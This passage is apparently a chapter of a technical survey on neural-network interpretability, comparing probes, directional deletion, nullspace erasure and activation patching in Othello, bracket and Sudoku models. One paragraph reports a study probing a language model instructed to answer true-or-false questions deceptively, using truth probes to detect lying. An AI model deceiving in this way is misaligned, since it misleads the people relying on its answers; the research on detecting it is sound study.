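The two black cases contain one "mine", one "yours" and one turn for each player, and so do the two white cases. No weighted sum of these two facts can therefore separate black from white, by the equal-sums test used earlier for hidden singles, but a nonlinear probe can combine them easily.

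So the nonlinear probe computed only a small last step itself. The control on an untrained network also supports this. If the probe could compute the captures from the list of moves, it should have done well there too, but its error was at least 25.4%.

### The Othello dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still warns that a nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. It then points to the later linear result.

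Garg measured how much of the board can be predicted without working out captures. The baseline is a model that is given which player placed each disc and when, but never flips a disc.

| Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 80% | 74.5% | Below the floor |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 80% | 89.2% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 81% | 98.6% | 92% |

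The linear score for "mine" and "yours" is therefore strong evidence that the network tracks captures, while the old linear score for black and white provides no evidence of this. In a further test with only linear probes, adding the activations to the placement information raised accuracy on "mine" and "yours" from 80.8% to 98.9% but did not improve accuracy on black and white. Garg's probes had less training data than those in the original papers, so Garg's scores may be too low.

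Other studies have extended the linear result. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of the rules and could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" linearly in all of them, though less accurately in early layers and in networks that had learned more than one variant. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used no supervised probes and matched the networks' representations to board positions without labelled pairs, with up to 99% accuracy. This is evidence about the layout of the board but not about the colours of the discs.

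*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure shared by the separate probes for each square, treating the square and the disc's owner as distinct parts. A similar question arises for Sudoku candidates, where 729 separate probes turned out to share a much smaller set of house directions.

The evidence now favours a linear representation of the board, at least when squares are labelled "mine" and "yours". Linear probes can read this variable almost perfectly, but they did not detect it until someone guessed the right labels.

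### Too weak or too strong

A stronger probe is less likely to miss a variable that the network represents in an unexpected form, but it can also compute a variable that the network never computed.

Hidden singles show how little strength a probe needs. Take a probe with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To detect whether 7 is a hidden single in cell C within row 1, the probe needs nine hidden units, one for each cell in the row:

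y(cell) = ReLU(1 − N(7) − F).

N(7) is the number of the cell's houses that hold a 7, and F is 1 if the cell is filled and 0 if it is empty. Both are sums of board entries. The unit outputs 1 if the cell is empty and can take a 7, and 0 otherwise. The probe's output layer then applies the earlier hidden-single test by subtracting the other eight outputs from the output for C.

If the activations contain the raw board in linear form, this probe detects every such hidden single even if the network has not computed any of them. With 729 hidden units, one for each cell and digit, a probe could do the same for every naked and hidden single on the board. The Othello work used probes of this general kind. A nonlinear probe's perfect score on singles would therefore be no better evidence of deduction by the network than a linear probe's perfect score on basic candidates.

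Rodrigues and Kang use linear probes for their main results on the recurrent solver, partly because a linear probe gives a direction that they can later remove. They add nonlinear probes to check whether a more flexible readout finds more information. Any extra information may come from the network or from the probe's own computation. Running the same nonlinear probe on the raw board would help distinguish the two.

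For Sudoku, the most informative probe is a linear one for hidden singles, tested on matched boards like the four drawn earlier, because a linear probe given only the raw board can't score perfectly on them. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not train probes for singles, so their probe scores don't show how well this one would do.

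## What it takes to show that a network uses a decoded variable

A perfect probe score shows only that the activations contain a variable. To find out whether the network uses it, experimenters change the activations while the network runs and observe the output. Such experiments on Sudoku networks have had mixed results. Editing decoded directions changes the next move of a transformer trained on solver traces, but deleting decoded directions from a recurrent solver has no more effect than deleting random ones. Both kinds of result need checking, because a deletion can leave the information in place and an edit can change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

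### Four claims and a test for each

Someone who says that a network "represents" 4 as a candidate in R5C3 could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The variable is decodable | Train a probe and score it on new boards | The probe beats the baselines |
| The output is fragile to one direction | Delete the probe's direction while the network runs | The output suffers more than after deleting a comparable random direction |
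| The output needs the variable | Delete directions until a new probe does no better than chance | The output suffers more than after deleting equally many random directions |
| Setting the variable steers the output | Move the activations to a different value of the variable | The output changes as the new value's meaning predicts |

To delete a direction, the experimenter scales the probe's weight vector to length 1, calls it ŵ, and replaces each activation vector h with

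h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

The product h·ŵ is the component of h along ŵ. If h = (5, 0) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), then h·ŵ = 3 and h′ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). Since h′ has no component along ŵ, the old probe gives the same answer on every board.

To steer, the experimenter moves h along the same direction until the probe gives the desired reading. Bhardwaj and colleagues use

h′ = h + ((new reading − old reading) / ‖w‖²) w,

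where w is the unscaled weight vector and ‖w‖ its length. They tried this on the robot-control model whose progress through a task they had decoded, raising the progress reading by 0.2 at the first layer. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not move towards those it would take later in the task. Progress was therefore decodable but not steerable along that direction, although the model might still use progress information stored along another one.

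Steering comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "use", because it tests a specific prediction. In the easy puzzle, R5C3 has the basic candidates 4 and 9. If an edit removes the 4, only 9 is left, so [R5C3=9] should become more likely, and the probabilities of moves in unrelated cells should barely change. A general loss of accuracy would not confirm that prediction.

### Deleting one direction can leave the information behind

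In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether deleting a probe's direction removes the information it targets. The experiments used transformers and several recurrent architectures, trained on tasks such as parity (whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of 1s so far) and bracket depth (how many brackets are currently open). After deleting the direction, Jiang ran a refit test, which requires training one extra probe on the edited activations.

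The new probes worked about as well as the old ones. Accuracy on bracket depth stayed at 1.000 in a transformer, and on parity it went from 0.987 to 0.988 in a Mamba network, a recurrent design. Across 60 trained networks, 58 of the new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

Jiang explains this with an example of two numbers. Let y be +1 or −1, and suppose a layer stores it twice, as h = (y, y). A probe that reads the first number has the direction (1, 0), and deleting this direction gives h′ = (0, y). The effect on the task depends on which number the later layers read:

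| Later layers read | Task after the deletion | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | Fails | Succeeds |
| The second number | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The network relies on y in both cases, but the deletion does no damage in one of them. A loss near zero therefore doesn't show that the network can do without the variable. Jiang argues that a large loss doesn't show need either, because a new probe can still decode the variable after the deletion. But if comparable random deletions do little harm, a large loss does at least show that later layers depend on something along the deleted direction.

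Information about a fact can survive deletion of the probe direction ŵ even if the network holds no exact second copy of that information. Let μ be the average change in the activations when the fact goes from false to true. The deletion leaves μ − (μ·ŵ)ŵ, which is zero only if ŵ points exactly along μ. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine of 0.30 between ŵ and μ in one language model. At that cosine, the deletion would leave √(1 − 0.30²), or about 95%, of μ's length.

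A probe's direction may also carry very little of the variation in the activations. In a pretrained Mamba model adapted to parity, the probe's direction carried no more variation than a random direction, and deleting it lowered performance by 0.02%. Jiang treats this result as uninformative. The choice of layer matters too. In a pretrained 12-layer transformer, the bracket-depth probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction did the most damage at the eighth.

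One direction can also mix features that the model depends on with others that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated such a mixture in a language model told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. The 100 features most closely aligned with a truth probe and the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive had only 12 in common.

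Deleting 16 features that appeared in both groups changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting sets of features that only the probe weighted heavily changed about 6%, and deleting random sets changed 1%. The difference was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, where deleting the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and deleting the probe's own changed 8.5%. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which parts of its direction affect the output.

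### Erasing everything that a linear probe can read

Iterative nullspace projection removes a variable more thoroughly. The experimenter trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. The experimenter then removes the subspace spanned by all the deleted directions from the running network. Erasing a property in this way and measuring the change in behaviour is called *amnesic probing*. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied the method to properties such as parts of speech in the language model BERT, and found that a high probe score did not mean that the model used the property to predict words.

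Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang also deleted random subspaces of the same size. The measure of damage is relative accuracy loss:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

For parity, where chance is 50%, a fall from 99% to 64% would be a loss of 35/49, or 0.71. These are the average results for two pretrained models that Jiang adapted to the task:

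| Model | Loss after erasure | Loss after random deletion | New probe's accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a transformer | 0.71 | 0.024 | 0.54 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.89 | 0.013 | 0.64 |

This reverses what deleting a single direction had suggested. Those deletions had lowered Pythia's parity score by at most 3.6 percentage points, with a spread between runs larger than the average drop, and had barely lowered Mamba's.

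The exact losses are uncertain. Each average comes from four training runs, and the Pythia runs had a standard deviation of 0.35. Erasure was also incomplete in most of the pretrained models. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions, a third of the models' width. On bracket depth, Pythia lost 0.42 from deleting random directions, compared with 0.92 from deleting the targeted ones, so a large part of the damage may have been unrelated to depth.

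In the small networks, erasure caused losses of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletion caused losses of at most 0.039. The main text reports that the earlier losses from single directions were at most 4.9%. But an appendix lists parity losses of 19% and 32% for two of these architectures, so the reversal may be less dramatic in those two cases.

One small Mamba network gave the opposite result. After Jiang erased 23 directions, a new parity probe was right 51.4% of the time, but the network still solved the task. This is much better evidence that a network doesn't need a variable at a given layer than if deleting a single direction had done no harm, because the new probe confirms that the linear information was gone.

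Showing that a network needs a decoded variable is easier in Jiang's tasks than it would be in Sudoku. Jiang's networks had to output the same parity or depth that the probes decoded, so those values had to reach the output somehow. A candidate set is an intermediate result, and a Sudoku network might choose the right move without it. A candidate set is also harder to erase selectively, because the same facts about a house determine the candidates of many cells.

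The method removes only information that a linear probe can read. Suppose a network stores whether a cell's row, column and box hold a 4 along three perpendicular directions of equal strength. The candidate probe then points along minus their sum, and deleting its direction subtracts the average of the three facts from each:

| Houses that hold a 4 | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
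| None, so 4 is a candidate | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Row | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) |
| Column | (0, 1, 0) | (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| Box | (0, 0, 1) | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) |
| Row and column | (1, 1, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

No linear probe can now separate the candidates from the other cases, because the vectors for a 4 in only the row, only the column and only the box average to (0, 0, 0). But a small nonlinear probe could check whether any of the three numbers differs from zero, and it would be wrong only when all three houses hold a 4. The network's later layers could make the same check. Jiang cites earlier work that blocked one kind of nonlinear probe, but another kind still recovered the information.

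### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Patching can fail in the opposite way, by changing the output through a part of the network that normally does nothing. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter runs the network on inputs A and B and changes B's activations to

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

This gives B the value that A has along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows what can go wrong, using the example of a network that copies its input x to its output. The network's three hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

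Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected number with the dormant one, and patch from the input 5 into the input 1:

| Run | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch produces the same output as a correct edit, but it leaves the third number unchanged. The difference in the first number sets the size of the edit, which pushes the second number to a value it never takes in normal operation.

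Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence that introduces Mary and John and stops just as John is handing something over. It should name Mary as the recipient. They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, and measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that a patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

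| Where they patched | Found direction | Without the part that later weights ignore | Whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect inside the MLP came from a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Replacing the whole MLP activation even slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect barely changed when the corresponding part, identified from the weights of three attention heads known to matter for this task, was removed. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching the residual stream, which all earlier layers must write to, and checking the result with further tests.

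Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard such effects as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons, and reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which everyone agrees is correct. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, the patch then has only 20% of its original effect, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

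That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. If the vector is scaled back to length 1, as the patching formula assumes, it has the full effect. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because this network has only one output and every direction that affects that output leaves the same remainder. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, although it gives very different results for the two places in GPT-2.

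Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that shifting about half of the preference is a lot for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. The residual-stream direction changed 74.8% of answers, so both sides can accept it as a success.

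The problem extends beyond directions that researchers optimise for their effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range. In its constructed examples, this can activate hidden pathways while the output still seems to confirm the hypothesis. An edit to a Sudoku network is therefore easier to trust if the resulting activations are similar to those the network produces on real boards.

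### Bracket sequences as a test case

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared decoding with intervention on a task whose correct procedure is known. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on balanced sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket still open and match its type. The networks did this with at least 98.2% accuracy even when the opening and closing brackets were ten or more positions apart.

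The researchers decoded the current depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values, and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, with a correlation of 0.35. They also read from the second layer's attention weights which open bracket the network was attending to. Then they intervened on each:

| Intervention | Change in long-distance accuracy, in percentage points |
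|---|---|
| Delete 2 distance directions | 0.0 |
| Delete 2 random directions | −19.7 |
| Delete 8 distance directions | −1.5 |
| Delete 8 random directions | −48.5 |
| Block attention to the matching open bracket | −96.7 |
| Block attention to a random position | −1.4 |

Deleting the depth directions also had no effect in the harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network needs the attention link but not the decoded depth and distance.

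The evidence for the attention link is strong. The random control is well matched, and the difference is very large and appears in all four harder versions. In one training run, the network learned to perform the same function in the first layer instead, so the link's location isn't fixed.

The evidence against the network using depth and distance is weaker. Sharma and colleagues report no refit test, so the information may have survived the deletions. Deleting random directions also did far more damage than deleting the decoded ones, which suggests that the decoded directions carried unusually little of the activations' variation. The probes read the residual stream after the final layer, where deletions come too late to affect the attention step. When they removed the distance directions from the vectors that determine the attention weights, attention to the matching bracket fell by 78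 to 89 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues accept that these directions probably help direct attention.

Their test on bracket type suggests that such deletions can miss a variable that the network needs. A linear probe on the residual stream identified the type of the matching bracket with 100% accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention link, even though the network can't choose the right closing bracket without that information. The deletion was most likely incomplete, as in Jiang's experiments.

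The two studies' results on depth are compatible. Jiang trained networks to report depth, so those networks needed it at the output, while Sharma and colleagues' networks only had to match the latest open bracket.

### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

Researchers can test a whole algorithm instead of one variable. They choose a map that turns activations into new coordinates, assign some of the coordinates to a variable in the algorithm, and swap the values of those coordinates between two inputs. They then convert the coordinates back into activations and let the network continue. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the map is a rotation, this is equivalent to patching along a set of directions.

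Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for any algorithm, some map achieves a perfect score if the map can be an arbitrary reversible function. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every input produces different activations at every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task. Because the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table, pairing each swap with activations that lead to the required output. This is the causal version of the problem with nonlinear probes, which can complete a deduction themselves.

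Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice, using the same kind of name-completion task as Makelov and colleagues and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Nonlinear maps scored 100% on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and during training their scores followed the model's actual performance much more closely than the nonlinear maps' scores did.

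The nonlinear map scored low when it was tested on names that weren't used to fit it, so testing on new cases can reveal that a map has memorised its answers. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so allowing only linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives an example where even a rotation or other linear map fits a false variable by using a neuron with no causal role in the model.

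A linear restriction can also miss variables that a network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but cites small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. A failed linear intervention is therefore weaker evidence that a variable is unused in a recurrent Sudoku solver than it might be elsewhere.

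For Sudoku, directions from ordinary probes have an advantage over fitted maps because their training uses only labels from the board, not the network's moves, so they can't have learned to produce the desired output. If editing a probe direction changes the right move, that is stronger evidence that the network uses the variable than the same result from a direction optimised to change that move.

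### What a convincing Sudoku test must include

- A probe and an edit that act on the same vector, at the same layer and position.
- A prediction made in advance, naming the moves that should become more likely, those that should become less likely and those that should stay the same. Candidate directions for the same digit overlap when cells share a house, so the prediction has to cover neighbouring cells too.
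- After a deletion, a refit test with both linear and small nonlinear probes.
- Random controls that match the edit in the number of directions and in how much the activations vary along them.
- Replacement values taken from real boards, so that the activations stay within their normal range.
- New boards for testing any direction or map that was fitted to the network's output, and the same procedure on an untrained network.
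- Several training runs, since networks with the same accuracy can learn different mechanisms.

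## Interventions on a Sudoku transformer trained on solver traces

Kniazev and Fijalkow intervened on their Sudoku network in three ways. They edited the directions that their house probes had found, removed individual attention heads, and switched off neurons in the last layer. The edits to the house directions have the largest effects but lack basic controls. The neuron experiment has a much better control, although it tests a different variable.

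### Editing a row, a column and a box

Suppose the network is about to write [R5C6=4] on the easy puzzle. If it uses house facts, marking a 4 as already present in row 5, column 6 and the central box should stop it. Kniazev and Fijalkow made this kind of edit on 300 boards. They took the activations at [clues_end], called x_before here, and the activations one step later, when the trace includes the next placement, called x_after. They then replaced x_before with

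x′ = x_before + Σ (ŵ_S·x_after − ŵ_S·x_before) ŵ_S.

The sum runs over the three houses S that contain the cell, and ŵ_S is the probe direction for "house S holds this digit", scaled to length 1. Each term is meant to set the component along one probe direction to its value after the move.

Before the edit, the target move was the network's top choice, with an average logit of 16.8.

| Where they edited | Fall in the target's logit | Top choice changed | New top choice legal on the original board |
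|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| L1 | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| L2 | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
| L3 | 23.7 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| L4 | 24.8 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
| L5 | 22.1 | 99.7% | 65.0% |
| L6 | 21.8 | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| L7 | 19.2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

The changed top choices provide little evidence beyond the logit drop, because once the target token's logit falls from 16.8 to about −8, some other token is almost certain to overtake it.

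The legality scores are harder to interpret. Any basic candidate counts as a legal placement, even if it is the wrong digit. On the easy puzzle, 22% of the 729 placement tokens are legal at the start, so 73% is far better than chance. Kniazev and Fijalkow take this score as a sign that the edited state remains coherent. But the unedited network probably ranks many legal moves just below its first choice, so any edit that suppressed the target would often move one of them into first place. The score is also almost the same at L0 as at L4, although the house probes work well only from layer 4 onwards.

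The edit can only rule moves out, so any placement that is illegal on the original board is also illegal on the edited board. So in 27% of the runs at L4, the new top choice was illegal on both boards.

### A more specific prediction

The easy puzzle shows what a stricter test could look like. It opens with three naked singles, and the edit for [R5C6=4] should create two more:

| Move | Before the edit | After the edit |
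|---|---|---|
| [R5C6=4] | Naked single | Illegal |
| [R5C7=1] | Naked single | Naked single |
| [R9C4=4] | Naked single | Naked single |
| [R5C3=9] | One of two candidates | Naked single |
| [R9C6=7] | One of two candidates | Naked single |

If later layers compute candidates from the edited house facts, [R5C3=9] and [R9C6=7] should become much more likely, even though the edit concerns only the digit 4. The published results can't show whether this happens, because they cover only the target's logit and whether the new top choice is legal.

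The Othello experiments that inspired this method used a stricter score. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg edited the network's activations to change a disc's owner on 1,000 test positions. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N moves and counted the errors. The edit reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

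The same score would need some care in Sudoku because the edit marks a 4 as present in all three houses but isn't designed to mark R5C6 as filled. The cell would then be empty with no possible digit. A contradiction like this leads to [pop] during a guess, but no guess is open at the end of the clues. Also marking the cell as filled would give the network a consistent board.

### Why an edit at L0 works at all

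Editing at L0 already lowers the target logit by 14, more than half the largest effect. But probes trained on the first three layers fail when applied to later layers, and Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the house representation is absent from those first three layers. They do not define L0.

L0 could mean the residual stream before the first layer. There, the vector at [clues_end] is the same on every board, apart from any positional information, so it can't hold house facts. A drop of 14 logits would then have to come from something else that the edit changes.

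L0 could instead mean the output of the first layer. This fits the table better, because the table has one row for each of the eight layers. The largest jump, from 15.1 to 23.7, would then fall at the fourth layer, where the house probes become nearly perfect. The early layers might hold partial house information in a form that later layers convert. The failure of early probes on later layers doesn't rule this out, because they would fail in that case too.

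However, L7 would then be the output of the last layer, with no later layer to use the edited house facts. The edit still lowers the target's logit by 19, so the probe directions would have to overlap with the target's token vector. Some overlap is likely because the token vectors are arranged by house.

The same overlap could also directly cause part of the 25-logit drop at L4, because an edit made there can persist to the output even if no later layer uses the house facts. The dot product of the edit and the target's token vector would roughly estimate this part. The prediction about new naked singles would be a better test, because direct suppression of 4s can't explain a specific rise in [R5C3=9]. That rise would require later layers to combine the missing 4 with the digits already excluded from that cell.

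### The missing controls

Kniazev and Fijalkow report no random-direction control, no edit for a wrong digit and no refit test. They acknowledge that their causal evidence for the house directions relies on a single patching method.

Putting a random direction into the formula would make too easy a control, because the edit would be tiny. In a space of 576 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1/√576, or 1/24, of the length of the difference between x_after and x_before. A fair control would move the activations as far as the real edit does. Jiang also used random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction, and deleting these lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004. This makes it less likely that changing a single direction causes general damage, but those networks were trained on other tasks, and the Sudoku edit is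 a different intervention.

The most useful control would mark a different digit as present in the same three houses. On the easy puzzle, marking a 9 in row 5, column 6 and the central box should not change the logit for [R5C6=4], because column 6 already rules out a 9 in that cell. If the logit still fell by 20 or more, the effect would depend little on which digit was marked.

The missing refit test is less of a problem because any copies of the house facts that survive this edit would normally weaken its effect, so they can't explain a large drop. The test would matter for a claim that the network can't work without these directions.

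The size of the drop is also uncertain because the formula treats the three directions as perpendicular. Suppose each pair has a cosine of ρ and each reading should change by δ. The formula adds all three corrections, so each reading actually changes by

δ(1 + 2ρ).

With a cosine of ρ = 0.2 between house directions, every reading overshoots by 40%. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report these cosines. The angles between their candidate probes suggest that the house directions are close to perpendicular at layer 6, but the fit is worse at layer 4, where the effect peaks. Solving for the three corrections together would remove the overshoot.

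*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) checks edits along chosen directions by comparing them with replacing the whole activation vector at the same place. In Sudoku, this would mean replacing x_before with x_after. If the full replacement lowered the target by only 10 logits, a 25-logit drop from editing three directions would suggest that the edit had an effect the network does not normally produce. A larger effect is a warning sign but not proof, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector.

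The house edits still support a limited causal claim. The probes were trained on board labels, not on the network's moves, yet moving the activations along the probes' directions reliably suppresses the move that the new values should forbid. Without a wrong-digit control, the experiment doesn't establish that the effect is specific to that digit. Because of the direct overlap, it also doesn't show whether later layers use the directions to work out candidates.

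### Removing attention heads

The second experiment examines how the rules of Sudoku affect the logits. Many heads in the middle layers attend from [clues_end] mainly to one house or to a group of three neighbouring houses. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared what these heads add to the residual stream with the token vectors to find which moves each head directly raises or lowers. One head attends to three neighbouring columns. In every cell of each column, it lowers the logits of digits the column already holds and raises the logits of digits it lacks.

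They then chose three heads and replaced each head's output at [clues_end] with its average over 1,280 other puzzles. This removes the head's information about the current board but keeps its usual contribution. The table gives the average change in the logits of illegal placements.

| Head | Region it covers | Change in that region | Change in a control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
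| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The control regions are of the same type as the heads' own, so this is good evidence that each head enforces the rules locally. But the effects are modest. A rise of 0.94 to 1.69 logits multiplies a move's odds by 2.6 to 5.4, which makes little difference to a move whose probability is close to zero. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report that any illegal move became the top choice. Several heads can cover the same house, so the remaining heads may have been enough to prevent illegal moves. Removing all the heads that cover one house would show how much the network depends on them.

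The heads in layers 5 and 6 can't be the original source of the house facts, because probes can already read those facts almost perfectly after layer 4. These heads attend to the clue positions themselves, so the network may have a second way to check the rules. An edit at [clues_end] does not alter those positions, so some later heads might still raise the logit of the digit that the house edit marked as present. However, effects of one or two logits would be too small to cancel a 25-logit drop.

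### Neurons that detect naked singles

The third experiment concerns the last MLP. Kniazev and Fijalkow first compared the residual stream just before this MLP with the token vectors (the logit lens) to see which moves already scored highest. The correct digit ranked first among the nine digits for its cell in 98.77% of 1,073,757 naked singles.

Accurate information about which digits each house contains is enough to produce this ranking. In a naked single, each of the eight wrong digits appears in at least one of the cell's houses, so the network could rank the correct digit first by lowering each digit's score once for every house that contains it. It would not need to detect that only one candidate was left.

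They then searched the MLP's 3,456 neurons for ones that do detect when a cell has exactly one candidate. For each cell and neuron, they took the neuron's average activation when the cell had exactly one candidate and subtracted the highest average for any other number of candidates. This gap was above 3 in 91 neurons. These neurons cover the whole board, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

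When one of these neurons fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount and barely affects other cells. It therefore makes the cell more likely to be filled next but doesn't change the ranking of its digits.

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 boards with two naked singles. On each board, they picked the cell that the network was about to fill and set the neuron or neurons for that cell to their average activation.

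| Placement | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Naked single whose neurons they ablated | −11.4 | −0.59 |
| Other naked single on the same board | +0.7 | Not reported |

A fall of 11.4 logits divides a move's odds by about 90,000, so the first placement lost almost all its probability. The second naked single is a strong control because it is on the same board and in the same run. If the ablation had damaged the network generally, both placements should have lost probability. The large drop also means that no other part of the network compensated for the ablated neurons.

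The reported direct boost of only 3.00 logits appears to conflict with a drop of 11.4. Kniazev and Fijalkow describe 3.00 as the boost from a firing neuron, but they calculated it from the neurons' output weights and not from their activations on actual boards. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its output weights, so 3.00 should be the boost per unit of activation. An activation 3.8 above the average would give

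3.8 × 3.00 = 11.4.

That is plausible, because the search selected neurons with an activation gap of more than 3. The calculation is approximate, since the boost varies from 0.87 to 4.48 between neurons and some cells have two such neurons. But the two figures are compatible after accounting for activation.

The neuron experiment is the clearest evidence that the network uses a variable related to candidates. That variable is whether a cell has exactly one candidate, not the full candidate set, so these neurons should be inactive whether a cell has three candidates or five.

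### Where to place and what to place

Because the neurons raise all nine digits of a cell about equally, each placement's logit has roughly two parts:

logit(cell, digit) = q(cell, digit) + B(cell).

Here q is the score before the last MLP, and B is the boost from the cell's naked-single neurons. B cancels out when we compare two digits in the same cell, so q determines which digit goes there. When we compare different cells, a boost of 11 logits can easily determine which cell is filled next.

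Shah and colleagues describe Sudoku solving as finding a cell to fill, then applying a strategy to fill it. Their network has to work in that order because of its three-token format. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network seems to work in the reverse order for naked singles, since the digits are already ranked within each cell when the last MLP boosts the cell to be filled.

The boost might also explain how the network follows the solver's order, since an extra 11 logits could put naked singles ahead of hidden ones. Nobody has tested this by ablating the neurons on boards that contain both kinds of single.

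Edits to single house directions also suggest that the network chooses the cell separately from the digit. The earlier forum post about this network gives an example where 8 is the only candidate in R2C6 and the network assigns [R2C6=8] a probability close to 1. Editing the activations to mark 8 as unavailable in row 2 made that probability tiny, but most of it shifted to other digits in R2C6 rather than to other cells. Editing the column or box direction had the same effect.

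All those other digits are illegal in R2C6, and the edited cell has no candidates left. A neuron that detected exactly one candidate should have switched off. The neuron may instead respond whenever at least eight digits are excluded, which would keep it active after the edit, but the post doesn't report its activation. The same behaviour could explain some of the illegal top choices after the three-house edits, especially on boards with only one naked single.

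### One naked single from clues to move

For [R5C6=4] on the easy puzzle, the separate findings fit together as follows:

| Stage | What would happen for R5C6 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By layer 4 | The stream holds that column 6 contains 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the central box contains 1, 2, 7 and 8 | House probes and edits |
| Layers 4 to 6 | Attention heads lower these eight digits in R5C6 | Head ablations |
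| Before the last MLP | 4 ranks first among the cell's nine digits | Logit lens |
| Last MLP | The neuron for R5C6 boosts all nine digits | Neuron ablations |
| Output | [R5C6=4] competes with the other two naked singles, [R5C7=1] and [R9C4=4] | Expected from the solver's random order |

Two of the three ablated heads cover exactly the regions required for this example, columns 4–6 and the central box. But the table combines averages from different experiments, and Kniazev and Fijalkow did not follow a single placement through every stage.

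They also don't explain how a head's query and key weights, which determine where it attends, direct it to the right clues. A head that covers columns 4–6 has to attend more to clues in those columns than to others, and the paper shows only that it does so on average.

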